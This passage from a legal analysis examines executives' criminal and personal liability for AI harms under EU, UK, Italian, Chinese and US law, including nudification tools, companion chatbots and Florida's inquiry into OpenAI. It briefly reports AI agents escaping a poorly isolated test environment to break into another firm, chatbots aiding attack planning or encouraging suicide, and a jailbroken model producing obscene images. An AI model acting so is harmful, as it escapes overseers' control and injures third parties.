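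The AI Act's definitions, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), determine whom a regulator can penalise. A "provider" develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. A "deployer" uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, and breaks the ban only if it uses the system in order to make the prohibited material. Either can be a "natural or legal person", so a regulator could fine an individual who runs a nudification app without a company.

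When a vice-president approves the launch of a tool that the company supplies under its own name, the company is the provider and pays any fine. The AI Act has no clause that makes officers liable for the company's breach. The ban also does not cover someone who uses the tool at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image, because that is personal use, although national criminal law may cover it.

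Member states can be stricter than the regulation. According to its preamble, they may attach penalties "of a criminal nature" to the ban, and prosecutors can still use other criminal laws against the same conduct. States must not try or punish someone twice for the same thing, but this rule will not usually protect an executive from prosecution when the company has already paid a fine. In *Orsi and Baldetti* (2017), the EU's highest court let Italy prosecute two company representatives over unpaid VAT after the tax authorities had penalised their companies, because the representatives and the companies were different persons.

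Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU when the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This suggests that the prospect of the ban did not scare their operators into closing them beforehand, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the fines, because no regulator could have completed a case by then.

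### Barring a manager under NIS2

NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires member states to make it possible to hold managers liable when their organisation breaches its duty to manage cybersecurity risks, but it does not require that liability to be criminal. The directive covers larger organisations in listed sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. Under Article 20, their management bodies must approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures, oversee them and undergo training.

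Article 32 also allows a temporary ban from management. If an essential entity has not responded to milder measures, the authority sets a deadline for it to fix the problem. If the entity misses the deadline, the authority can ask the competent body or court to bar its chief executive or legal representative from managerial functions there until the entity complies.

This ban can remove a chief executive from their position, but it is not a criminal conviction. Nobody has to prove a crime, the manager gets no criminal record and cannot go to prison, and the ban ends when the organisation complies. It also covers only that organisation, so the manager could in principle run another one. If a British court disqualifies a convicted director, the ban covers every company and does not end when one of them complies.

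NIS2 would rarely apply to harm caused by AI. It covers cloud services and data centres, but not AI developers as such. Social networks normally count as important entities, to which the temporary ban does not apply. The duties concern the security of networks and information systems, so a chief executive whose company had excellent security would comply with NIS2 even if the company's AI tool altered photos of children to make them appear nude.

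The directive fits an escaped hacking agent better. Article 21 requires organisations to limit the impact of security incidents on their own customers and on other services. If a large cloud company covered by the directive tested its models in a poorly isolated environment and its agents broke into another firm, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, an authority could order the company to improve the isolation. The chief executive would risk a temporary ban only if the company failed to obey, which is closer to the British approach than to punishment for the intrusion itself.

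### The 2024 directive on violence against women

Article 5 of Directive 2024/1385 requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally produce or alter images so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then make them accessible to the public online, without that person's consent. The requirement applies only where the conduct is likely to cause that person serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison, and states have until 14 June 2027 to comply.

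The offence does not cover everything the image tool produces. It excludes images that users make but do not make public. The part of article 5 on genuine images mentions sexual activities and intimate parts, but the part on fakes mentions only sexual activities. States may therefore not have to criminalise a fake that shows someone standing naked, though they are free to do so.

The directive has no provision specific to executives. It does require states to punish aiding and abetting, so an executive who knowingly helps users publish such images could be liable. Each state applies its own rules on what an accomplice must know and do. Prosecutors in every state bound by the directive will be able to build a case on the user's crime, but the directive will not make it easier to prove an executive's connection to that crime.

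### Parliament's call for personal liability

In November 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to "consider introducing personal liability for senior management" where a company's breaches are serious and persistent (*Protection of minors online*, 2025, paragraph 29). The aim was to encourage companies to comply.

The European Parliament's request is limited to the protection of minors under articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create. A small companion chatbot or a stand-alone nudification app has no such duties. Parliament's press release on the vote, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*, described the idea more broadly, as covering the Digital Services Act "and other relevant laws". Parliament did not say whether the liability should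 be criminal. It could have meant fines on managers, a ban like the one in NIS2, or prison.

The resolution was not binding, and the European Commission has not taken up the idea in its formal response. That response, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution of 26 November 2025* (2026), groups paragraph 29 with thirteen others under the enforcement of the Digital Services Act. It describes investigations of companies, including TikTok, four pornography sites, and X over sexual images generated by Grok, but does not mention the liability of managers.

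In its reply, the Commission did not place paragraph 29 under its headings for stronger laws to protect minors or for its planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law. It therefore seems to have treated a request for a new kind of liability as a request to enforce existing law, which contains no such liability. The Commission did not reject the idea, but its reply gives little reason to expect a proposal soon.

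### National rules in Spain and Germany

Some governments are moving ahead without waiting for the Commission. On 3 February 2026 the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced in Dubai that Spain would make platform executives criminally liable for failing to remove illegal or hateful content. He also promised to make it an offence to manipulate algorithms so that they amplify illegal content.

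It is unclear how far the plan for executives has progressed. In 2025, before the plan was announced, the government sent Congress a bill on protecting children online. The bill would punish sharing sexual deepfakes with up to two years in prison, but that offence is aimed at the people who share the images rather than executives. Until Spain enacts the new offence for executives, its prosecutors must use ordinary criminal law.

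EU law limits how Spain could word the offence. An offence that ignored the hosting exemption would be open to legal challenge. In *Google Ireland* (2023), the EU's highest court held that Austria could not subject platforms established in another member state to general duties to deal with illegal content. Many large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. Spain would probably find it easier to defend an offence of disobeying a judge's order about particular content than an offence of moderating badly. Ireland itself can already prosecute senior managers whose companies ignore its online safety regulator.

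Germany has an older and more general rule. Under section 130 of its Act on Regulatory Offences, the authorities can fine the owner of a business who intentionally or negligently fails to supervise it, if proper supervision would have prevented a punishable breach or made it much harder to commit. Section 9 extends this to directors. The fine can reach €1 million if the breach was a crime.

A German director could therefore be fined personally for failing to notice a problem, without being convicted of a crime. The rule might cover a director who set up no checks on the AI systems the company released. Defence lawyers could argue that the rule does not apply to fines that come from an EU regulation with its own system of penalties.

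### Italy's planned offence of neglecting AI safety

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, creates a deepfake offence and includes a plan for offences concerning AI safety. Under article 612-quater of the Penal Code, it is a crime to cause a person unjust harm by spreading, without consent, images, videos or voices that were falsified or altered using AI and could pass as genuine. The sentence is one to five years in prison. In most cases, the victim must make a complaint before the offence can be prosecuted.

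That offence targets the person who spreads the fake. Article 24 is more relevant to executives. It authorises the government to create offences by decree for people who fail to adopt or update safety measures when they produce AI systems, put them into circulation or use them professionally. The failure could be intentional or negligent, and it would have to create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state. The government must also define when individuals are liable, taking account of how much control they actually had over the system.

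Parliament gave the government twelve months to act, until October 2026. It is unclear whether the government met this deadline. The authorisation in article 24 does not itself create an offence, so nobody can go to prison under it until a decree is in force, and the decree could not apply to earlier conduct.

The idea has a precedent in Italian workplace law, which punishes people who deliberately leave out equipment meant to prevent accidents. In December 2007 a fire at a ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin killed seven workers. The company had postponed spending on fire safety there because it planned to close the plant. The courts eventually sentenced Harald Espenhahn, the chief executive of the Italian subsidiary, to nine years and eight months in prison for manslaughter and for leaving out safety measures.

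Creating a danger would be enough for the offence in article 24, even if nobody was hurt. This would avoid the problem of causation that makes homicide charges against AI executives so difficult. However, engineers still disagree about what makes an AI model safe, whereas a steelworks manager can look up what fire protection a plant needs. Law 132 partly addresses this problem by providing that it adds no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. The decree would therefore have to rely largely on European safety standards, many of which are not finished.

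### The image tool in Italy

Suppose the vice-president works in Milan, and users spread 3,000 of the tool's fake nudes each month. If the fakes look genuine and harm the people shown, each user risks one to five years in prison under article 612-quater.

The vice-president did not spread anything, so prosecutors would have to prove complicity. Italian law helps them somewhat more than English law does, because a court can find intent where the defendant foresaw a crime and accepted it as a consequence of going ahead. In the ThyssenKrupp case, Italy's highest court treated a defendant's willingness to act the same way had the result been certain as a sign of such acceptance. The court did not find that Espenhahn had accepted the deaths, and the convictions for them were for negligence. An email from the vice-president saying that the launch was worth some abuse would be strong evidence. The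 3% test result alone would not be, since the vice-president may have hoped that the filter would work.

If the government has adopted a decree that follows article 24 closely, much of the case against the vice-president becomes easier to prove. Releasing the tool without a working filter is a failure to adopt a safety measure, and the vice-president had enough control to delay the launch. Negligence would be enough, so not having read the test report would be a poor defence, unlike in the English case of *R v Rose*.

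The prosecution would probably still fail, because article 24 requires a concrete danger to life or physical safety. A fake nude can humiliate someone and make them lose their job, but it does not normally create that kind of danger. A prosecutor could point to the risk that the victim would attempt suicide, but would have to show that this risk was real in the circumstances, not just that victims sometimes do.

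The same vice-president would face a much greater risk of criminal liability for releasing a companion chatbot that encouraged suicidal users, or an agent capable of shutting down a hospital's computers. With either product, the offence could be complete before anyone died. To cover the image tool, Italy would need to protect privacy or sexual dignity as well as safety, or make it a crime to break the EU's nudification ban. The ban's preamble leaves room for the second option, but article 24's safety offence is too narrow, so the Italian Parliament would probably have to pass another law.

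## Supplying a forbidden product or output

Companies that breach the EU's ban on nudification apps face only financial penalties, unless a member state adds criminal ones. In 2026 Britain made supplying such a tool a crime for which individuals can be imprisoned. The crime can be complete before anyone has used the tool, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a user committed an offence. The prosecutor also doesn't have to prove that the company first disobeyed the regulator, Ofcom.

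### The British image-generator offences

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has separate offences for tools that make child sexual abuse images and tools that make fake intimate images. In both, the forbidden "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offences cover both downloadable models and websites that run a model on their own servers.

| | Child abuse images (section 72) | Fake intimate images (section 99) |
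|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply the tool | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply the tool |
| Which tools | One "made or adapted for use" in creating the images | One that a reasonable person would consider the defendant to be making or supplying for that use |
| Main defence for a supplier | Did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the tool was | Took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown |
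| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| Officer liability | Consent or connivance | Consent or connivance |
| In force | Apparently not yet | Since 29 June 2026 |

The test in section 99 is what a reasonable person would have thought the tool was for, not what the defendant privately intended. A founder might call an undressing app a "fashion simulator", but a jury can consider its advertising, results and customers. Section 72 has no such test. Its defence of ignorance protects people who possess or supply a tool, but not those who make or adapt one.

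Both sections require the defendant to "prove" a defence, which normally means showing that it is more likely than not to be true. This is probably harsher than the rule on reasonable excuses for ignoring Ofcom's order. A court could lighten the burden if it thought the wording was unfair under human rights law.

Ministers wanted section 99 to be broad. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) told the opposition that the section would cover apps, websites, AI models and bots, whether or not the people in the images had consented. A company that makes such images for consenting adult performers therefore needs the defence and would have to show that it properly checked who had consented.

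The officer clauses are narrower than the one in the Online Safety Act because they don't cover neglect. But anyone can commit the main offences directly, and an engineer who trains a model to undress people has "made" the tool. The engineer may be easier to convict than a chief executive who never asked what the engineer was building. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months for either offence goes on the sex offenders' register.

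A website that hosts a generator uploaded by a user is exempt if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. The exemption does not cover a company's own tool. Safety testers need separate protection because section 72 covers possession alone. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says ministers can permit organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing.

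### Whether a general-purpose model is covered

A general image model can make child abuse images if someone gets past its safeguards, but that probably does not mean anyone "made or adapted" it for that purpose. English law has long used almost the same words for offensive weapons. A flick knife is made for causing injury and a deliberately broken bottle is adapted for it, but a kitchen knife is neither, even though people use kitchen knives to kill. The law on weapons also covers an ordinary object that someone carries intending to hurt people, but section 72 has no equivalent provision.

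Debates in the House of Lords support this reading. On 2 March 2026 Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on children's safety online, said the government had narrowed the offence to files "deliberately and exclusively created" to make abuse images. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, complained that the bill did not address general-purpose models that users could manipulate, according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Kidron proposed requiring companies to assess and reduce the risk that their models could produce such images, but the Lords rejected her amendment by 145 votes to 121.

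The Act does not use the word "exclusively", so someone who trains a general model further on abuse images has adapted it for making them, even if it can still generate landscapes. Removing a safety filter is a harder case. An engineer who removes one because customers have asked for abuse images has probably adapted the model for that purpose, but this is not obvious if the reason was that the filter blocked too many holiday photographs.

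Section 99 could cover more general tools, because a reasonable person can take account of "all the circumstances". A photo editor with an "undress" button is a generator of intimate images even if most customers only use it to change the background. The law firm Kingsley Napley reads the offence more narrowly, as aimed at software designed to strip clothes from photographs. Suppliers of such software will be the easiest to prosecute, but the section does not mention design. A tool designed for something else could be covered if the company keeps supplying it after undressing people has become one of its main uses.

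The EU's ban is stricter on general-purpose tools because it can cover a poorly safeguarded image editor regardless of what a reasonable person would consider its purpose.

### Baroness Kidron's chatbot clauses

Kidron also tried to make it a crime to supply a dangerous chatbot. As she told the Lords in March, when a chatbot entraps a child, the police do not treat it as a person, so they have no perpetrator to pursue. Her clause on terrorism and national security, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, contained three offences:

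- creating, supplying or otherwise making available a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism or real-world violence, suggests tactics or targets for it, threatens national security, or encourages activity that threatens public safety;
- making a chatbot available without assessing the risk that it would produce such content;
- identifying such a risk and failing to take steps to reduce or manage it before releasing the chatbot to the public.

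Each offence carried up to five years in prison. A second clause, with the same maximum, applied a similar scheme to all illegal content. For users under 18, it added legal content harmful to children, chatbots likely to mislead a child into thinking they were human, and designs that coercively prolonged a conversation. It also covered content "detrimental to equality of treatment", which is very vague for an offence punishable by up to five years in prison.

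Under the remaining clauses, printed in the House of Lords' *Marshalled List of Motions and Amendments* (2026), an officer would be guilty of a company's offence if proved to have consented to it or connived in it. Ofcom could ask a court to restrict access to the chatbot, and a person at risk of serious harm could ask for an order against its provider. A company would have a defence if it proved that it had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users a clear way to report the content.

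### How strict the wording was

The main offence required only that the chatbot "produces" listed content, and set no threshold for how often or how easily. A chatbot that did so once in every ten million conversations, and had a million conversations a day, would produce such content about 36 times a year. Almost any popular general chatbot would therefore have met the definition, and its developer would have had to rely on the defence.

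Kidron cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan attacks in the United States, including a school shooting.

Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, objected that the offences would "criminalise individuals without requiring intent or knowledge" and that risk assessment and mitigation would count only as a defence. De Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* also reports his objection that the offences would not reach overseas companies. His criticism of the defence partly applies to the government's own section 99, which also makes suppliers prove that they took reasonable steps. But section 99 first requires the prosecutor to show what the tool was supplied for, whereas under Kidron's clause one bad answer would have been enough to shift the burden of proof to the company.

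In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones praised the amendments for creating "strict offences" and for holding senior executives personally liable. The offences were strict for whoever created or supplied the chatbot, which could have included a junior engineer, but an executive charged as an officer would have been guilty only if they had consented to the offence or connived in it. Most people who run AI companies know that their chatbots sometimes produce dangerous answers, so consent or connivance would rarely have been hard to prove, and executives would have depended on the defence almost as much as their companies.

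Kidron's clauses had one clear advantage over ordinary criminal law. They made it an offence to fail to look for a risk, whereas under ordinary criminal law that failure can help the defence, as it did in *R v Rose*.

The drafting needed more work. Read literally, the second clause required a companion chatbot's risk assessment to ensure that the chatbot suggested users should have no other relationships, though Kidron surely meant the opposite. She had offered to work with both sides of the House to improve the text before the bill passed. A narrower offence could have covered chatbots that readily and repeatedly produce the worst content.

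### Parliament's rejection of the clauses

On 18 March 2026 the Lords approved the terrorism and national security clause by 203 votes to 148 (Church in Parliament, *Votes*, 2026). The related clauses also went into the bill. The same evening, peers voted 83 to 64 for the government's alternative, a power to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act by regulations.

Hanson argued that the technology was changing too quickly for fixed definitions and that ministers should consult before regulating. Kidron replied that the government was adding duties to a system that already enforced its rules badly. She told the Lords that the Online Safety Act had produced one civil fine, of £55,000. That figure was too low if she meant fines imposed, because Ofcom had announced a £1 million fine against a pornography company in December 2025. She may have meant money collected, and her complaint was fair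 on that measure because Ofcom had collected only £135,000 by October.

The House of Commons rejected Kidron's clauses on 14 April and offered instead a report on the government's progress towards the regulations, which she called "process not action". She also objected that the regulations would leave parents and children with nowhere to go for help, according to Parallel Parliament. Two days later she asked the Lords to insist on her clauses and lost by 121 votes to 115.

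The Crime and Policing Act therefore contains no general offence of supplying a dangerous chatbot. Clyde & Co's summary mentions an offence of making available chatbots that generate prohibited content, but this seems to describe the clauses Parliament rejected. In June, almost two months after the Commons had voted down the amendments, RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still said that they would go to the Commons.

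Kidron was right that the government's approach is slower. It gives executives far more time because they commit a crime only if they defy an order, whereas under her proposal they would have committed one by releasing the product. But to enforce her offences, the police would have needed the staff and technical knowledge to investigate AI companies. Prosecutors might also have been reluctant to charge anyone under such broad wording.

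### The Alien Chat convictions in China

The closest case so far to a conviction for text a model generated comes from Shanghai. In 2023 two developers, whom the press calls Wang and Li, created Alien Chat, an app offering "emotional companionship". It ran on an overseas AI model, according to China Daily, and users paid for membership. Police detained the developers in April 2024 after finding explicit content in the chat histories.

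*Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (The Star, 2026) reports that the two developers were charged with producing pornographic material for profit. China bans pornography even for adults, so prosecutors did not need to show that the conversations had hurt anybody. They could show that the app made money from membership fees, which ComplexDiscovery puts at more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) from 24,000 of its 116,000 registered users. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

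The developers wrote the instructions, or prompts, that shaped how the model answered every user, though they did not write the sexual replies themselves. According to the OECD's *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* (2026), the court found that they had intentionally modified these prompts to generate obscene content and make money from it, and that this directly enabled the illegal output. The prompts were therefore evidence of both what the developers did and what they intended.

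The court did not convict the developers simply because a model had unexpectedly produced something obscene, so the case is much less alarming for an executive whose chatbot produces forbidden output despite serious efforts to prevent it. A prosecutor in another country with a suitable offence could use the same kind of evidence, such as an instruction to a companion chatbot never to discourage suicide.

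The convictions are not final. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* that the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court began hearing the developers' appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned it to obtain expert opinions on technical questions. If the overseas model would have written similar replies without the modified prompts, or if users were mainly responsible for getting round its limits, it would be harder to say that the developers produced the material. There seemed to be no report of a ruling by early December 2026.

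Lawyers have also argued about whether it matters that the chats were private. They did not reach the public as a pornographic website does, but the charge concerned producing the material, not spreading it. Article 9 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI also makes it harder to blame the user, because it gives the service provider the responsibilities of a content producer.

Chinese courts have since convicted other people who supplied or modified AI tools. The OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026) describes convictions of people who sold tools and tutorials for making pornography. In a case reported in September, a court in Zhejiang sentenced a former game programmer called Zheng and five others. They had modified a model to bypass its safety controls and used it to make hundreds of thousands of obscene images, according to the OECD's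 *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026). Because Zheng's group sold the images, a prosecutor in another country where they were illegal would hardly need a special offence for AI tools.

### Tennessee's felony bill

A Tennessee bill went further than Kidron's clauses. It would have made it a crime to train a chatbot in certain ways, whether or not the chatbot ever produced anything harmful. State senator Becky Massey introduced it as Senate Bill 1493 in December 2025, and it listed eight forbidden practices. One was knowingly training an AI to encourage suicide. PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* reports that others were training it to "provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversations" and to act as a companion. Each would have been a Class A felony, which in Tennessee carries 15 to 60 years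 in prison.

The knowledge requirement would have protected a developer whose chatbot became a companion by accident, but not one who deliberately trained a chatbot to comfort people, even if the chatbot did so safely. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) objected that the bill would criminalise mainstream features of almost every major chatbot.

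Legislators removed the felony before passing the bill. The version that became law on 22 May 2026 only requires a Tennessee advisory commission to study AI and report by 31 January 2027, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026). The original bill "would have made it a felony" to train an AI in these ways, according to the commission's research plan (TACIR, 2026).

### The image tool as a forbidden product

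The vice-president approved a general image editor after reading that 3% of attempts to make a fake nude with it succeeded. Under section 99, the prosecutor must first show that a reasonable person would think the company supplied the editor for making such images. If users make 100 million edits a month and a million of them are attempts to make a fake nude, the editor looks like an ordinary product with a serious fault. The company would probably not be guilty, so the vice-president would not be guilty as its officer either.

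If users make only two million edits a month, the same million attempts are half of the total. A reasonable person might conclude that the company was supplying an undressing tool, especially if the company had seen these figures and kept selling subscriptions. An advertisement hinting that the editor could remove clothes would support that conclusion, even at launch.

The company would then have to prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images. A 3% success rate does not by itself defeat this defence, because even a good filter can fail. But the company would struggle to prove the defence if its engineers had offered a better filter and the vice-president had refused to delay the launch for it.

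If the company is guilty, the case against the vice-president is fairly simple. A vice-president who knows what the tool does and approves its release has consented, provided that someone with this much authority counts as a manager. A vice-president who approved the launch without reading the test would have a better defence than under the Online Safety Act, because neglect is not enough for liability here.

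The timing is much worse for the vice-president than under the Online Safety Act. If the generator is forbidden, the company commits the section 99 crime as soon as it offers the tool to customers, and installing a filter later does not undo the crime.

Supplying the generator to another company's social network would help avoid liability under the Online Safety Act, but not under section 99, which applies to whoever makes or supplies the generator.

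Section 72 poses less risk to the vice-president, even if some of the images show children. The editor can make such images, but the company did not make or adapt it for that purpose. The risk would be greater if engineers retrained the model to produce them and the vice-president approved the new version.

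## Liability by position: the United States

Under the American responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be guilty of a violation because they had the power to prevent it. Courts have applied the doctrine to mislabelled drugs, rats in a food warehouse and contaminated eggs. It could already apply to some medical AI, but it does not cover chatbots or image tools in general.

### Dotterweich, Park and the DeCosters

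Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs, although he had no personal part in the shipments. The jury could not agree on the company but convicted Dotterweich, who received a fine and 60 days' probation. An appeal court overturned his conviction, but the Supreme Court restored it by five votes to four in *United States v Dotterweich* (1943). The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act did not mention a guilty mind, and the majority held that the offence covered anyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction. They thought it fairer to put the risk on people who could find out about the danger than on customers who could not.

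The majority declined to define a responsible share, but *United States v Park* (1975) made the rule clearer. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Park, and a second inspection two months later found rodents still there. Park said he had asked a senior colleague about the problem and learned that the local manager was dealing with it. A jury convicted him on five counts, and he was fined $250 in total. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, ruling that the prosecutor must show that the executive had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so.

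Quality Egg, a company run by Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, sold eggs that caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, which may have made about 56,000 people ill. The DeCosters pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. The judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. A federal appeal court upheld the sentences in 2016 by two votes to one. One of the two judges in the majority relied on the trial judge's finding that the DeCosters had been negligent, so the case is weak authority for imprisoning an executive who did nothing wrong.

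An executive has a defence if preventing the violation was objectively impossible. Once the executive produces some evidence of this, the prosecutor must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Courts apply the defence strictly. In 1976 a federal appeal court refused it to a Hawaiian food company that had let birds into its warehouse, because a wire cage was an obvious remedy and the company had been slow to build one.

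### Which laws the doctrine applies to

The doctrine is a way of reading particular criminal statutes, so prosecutors cannot use it on its own. It applies mainly to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a first offence without intent to mislead carries up to a year in prison. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act expressly include "any responsible corporate officer" among those who can commit their offences, but most of those offences still require negligence or knowledge. In 1991 an appeal court overturned the conviction of a waste company's president because the hazardous waste law required knowledge, and his position could not substitute for it.

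No federal AI statute invokes the doctrine. Congress has passed no general AI safety law with criminal offences to which it could apply, and federal judges cannot create crimes. They usually assume that Congress intended to require a guilty mind, even when a statute does not mention one. In *Staples v United States* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to make an exception for machine guns, partly because many Americans own guns innocently, and the same could be said of chatbots. The current administration is also hostile to offences that require no guilty mind. An executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 describes strict liability in federal regulations as "generally disfavored".

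The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices, including software intended to diagnose disease. If a company sells a diagnostic AI system without the FDA authorisation it needs, its chief executive could be convicted without proof that they knew authorisation was missing. Prosecutors already bring similar cases over ordinary devices. In 2016 a Boston jury acquitted two former executives of the device maker Acclarent of fraud but convicted them of misdemeanours over a sinus device that the company promoted for an unapproved use. A general chatbot that answers health questions is harder to classify as a device, because classification depends largely on what the company intends the product for.

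### Bills in Congress

There seems to be no report of a federal bill that would extend the doctrine to AI. The nearest proposal, Senator Elizabeth Warren's Corporate Executive Accountability Act of 2019, was not specific to AI. It would have made it a crime for executives of companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to negligently allow certain violations by the company. Congress did not pass it.

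Three AI bills that senators introduced in late 2025 carried over into 2026. As introduced, they treat individuals as follows:

- The AI LEAD Act would let victims and governments sue over defective AI systems. It creates no crime.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them for federal testing. The penalty for refusing is a civil one of at least $1 million a day.
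- The GUARD Act would make it a crime to supply a chatbot while knowing of, or recklessly disregarding, a risk that it will draw children into sexual conversations or encourage suicide. An individual could commit this offence, but the maximum penalty is a $100,000 fine, with no prison term.

An executive's position alone would not establish guilt under any of the three. The leaders of several large AI companies also signed an accord at the White House in late September 2026, promising internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety. Tsetis welcomes the accord but points out that it is voluntary and makes nobody personally accountable.

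### What prosecutors must use instead

Without the doctrine, prosecutors have to rely on general crimes, each of which requires a mental state that is difficult to prove against an AI executive.

| Charge | Mental element | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting | Intent to help the crime happen | The company sells the same product to everyone and gains nothing from the crime |
| Computer crime | Usually intent to gain access or cause damage | Nobody may have intended an AI agent's intrusion, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face |
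| Fraud | Intent to deceive someone out of money or property | Releasing a dangerous product is not in itself a lie |
| Manslaughter | Usually recklessness or serious negligence | The executive must have had reason to expect a death, and another person may have chosen to kill |

The Supreme Court made aiding and abetting harder to prove in 2025, in *Smith & Wesson v Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico had sued American gun makers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling their guns to traffickers. The Court held unanimously that this was not enough. A company that knows some customers will misuse its product, and does too little to stop them, has not necessarily aided and abetted their crimes. The case was civil, but the Court used the criminal law's definition of aiding and abetting.

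Manslaughter requires a less culpable state of mind than murder. In Florida, it includes a death caused by "culpable negligence", which means consciously doing something that the defendant knew, or should have known, was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. A prosecutor could argue that a death becomes likely once enough people use a chatbot that helps with violent plans. But deaths also become likely once enough people drive cars, and courts do not hold car makers guilty of manslaughter for that reason alone. The argument would be much stronger if an executive had ignored warnings about a particular defect or user.

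### Florida's criminal inquiry into OpenAI

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a mass shooting that had killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University a year earlier. Perry (2026) reported in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. Uthmeier later expanded the investigation to the murders of two University of South Florida students because the suspect had also used ChatGPT.

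The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Uthmeier as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". He cited Florida's rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. But Florida's standard jury instructions also require the helper to have consciously intended the crime to take place, and ChatGPT has no intent that a court would recognise. American law can attribute an employee's crime to a company, but no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI knew of Ikner's plans or wanted him to succeed.

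Uthmeier seems to recognise the difficulty. He called the inquiry "uncharted territory" (Law360, *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*) and said it concerned possible criminal culpability "for a corporation" (The Floridian, *James Uthmeier Claims OpenAI, ChatGPT Aided FSU Mass Shooter*, 2026). OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but denied responsibility, and said it had proactively shared information with the police (Fortune, 2026).

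The state's subpoena suggests that investigators are also interested in individuals. The state asked for OpenAI's policies on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. It also asked for charts of the company's executives and senior managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting. Such charts could show who was in charge of safety. They would be enough to start a case under *Park*, but they would not show what any of these people knew or intended, which a prosecutor must prove in a case about aiding murder.

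### The civil suit against OpenAI and Altman

On 1 June 2026 Florida Attorney General Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court. The *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. It alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features to release and pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review, and it seeks to hold him "personally liable". The count closest to an ordinary crime, fraudulent misrepresentation, names only OpenAI.

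None of these claims could send Altman to prison. The state is seeking damages, court orders and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. A violation is wilful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state does not have to prove that Altman meant to mislead anyone. The state says tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in Florida are under 13. If a court counted 20,000 of them as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

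OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went before Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September a federal judge sent it back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling decided only which court should hear the case.

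### Florida's proposed penalties

On 8 September Uthmeier proposed a law that would make companies criminally liable when their AI systems take part in crimes. It would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes such a system, including one with "practical control" over its design, training or safety settings, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The penalties would be fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and possibly suspension of the company's business in Florida.

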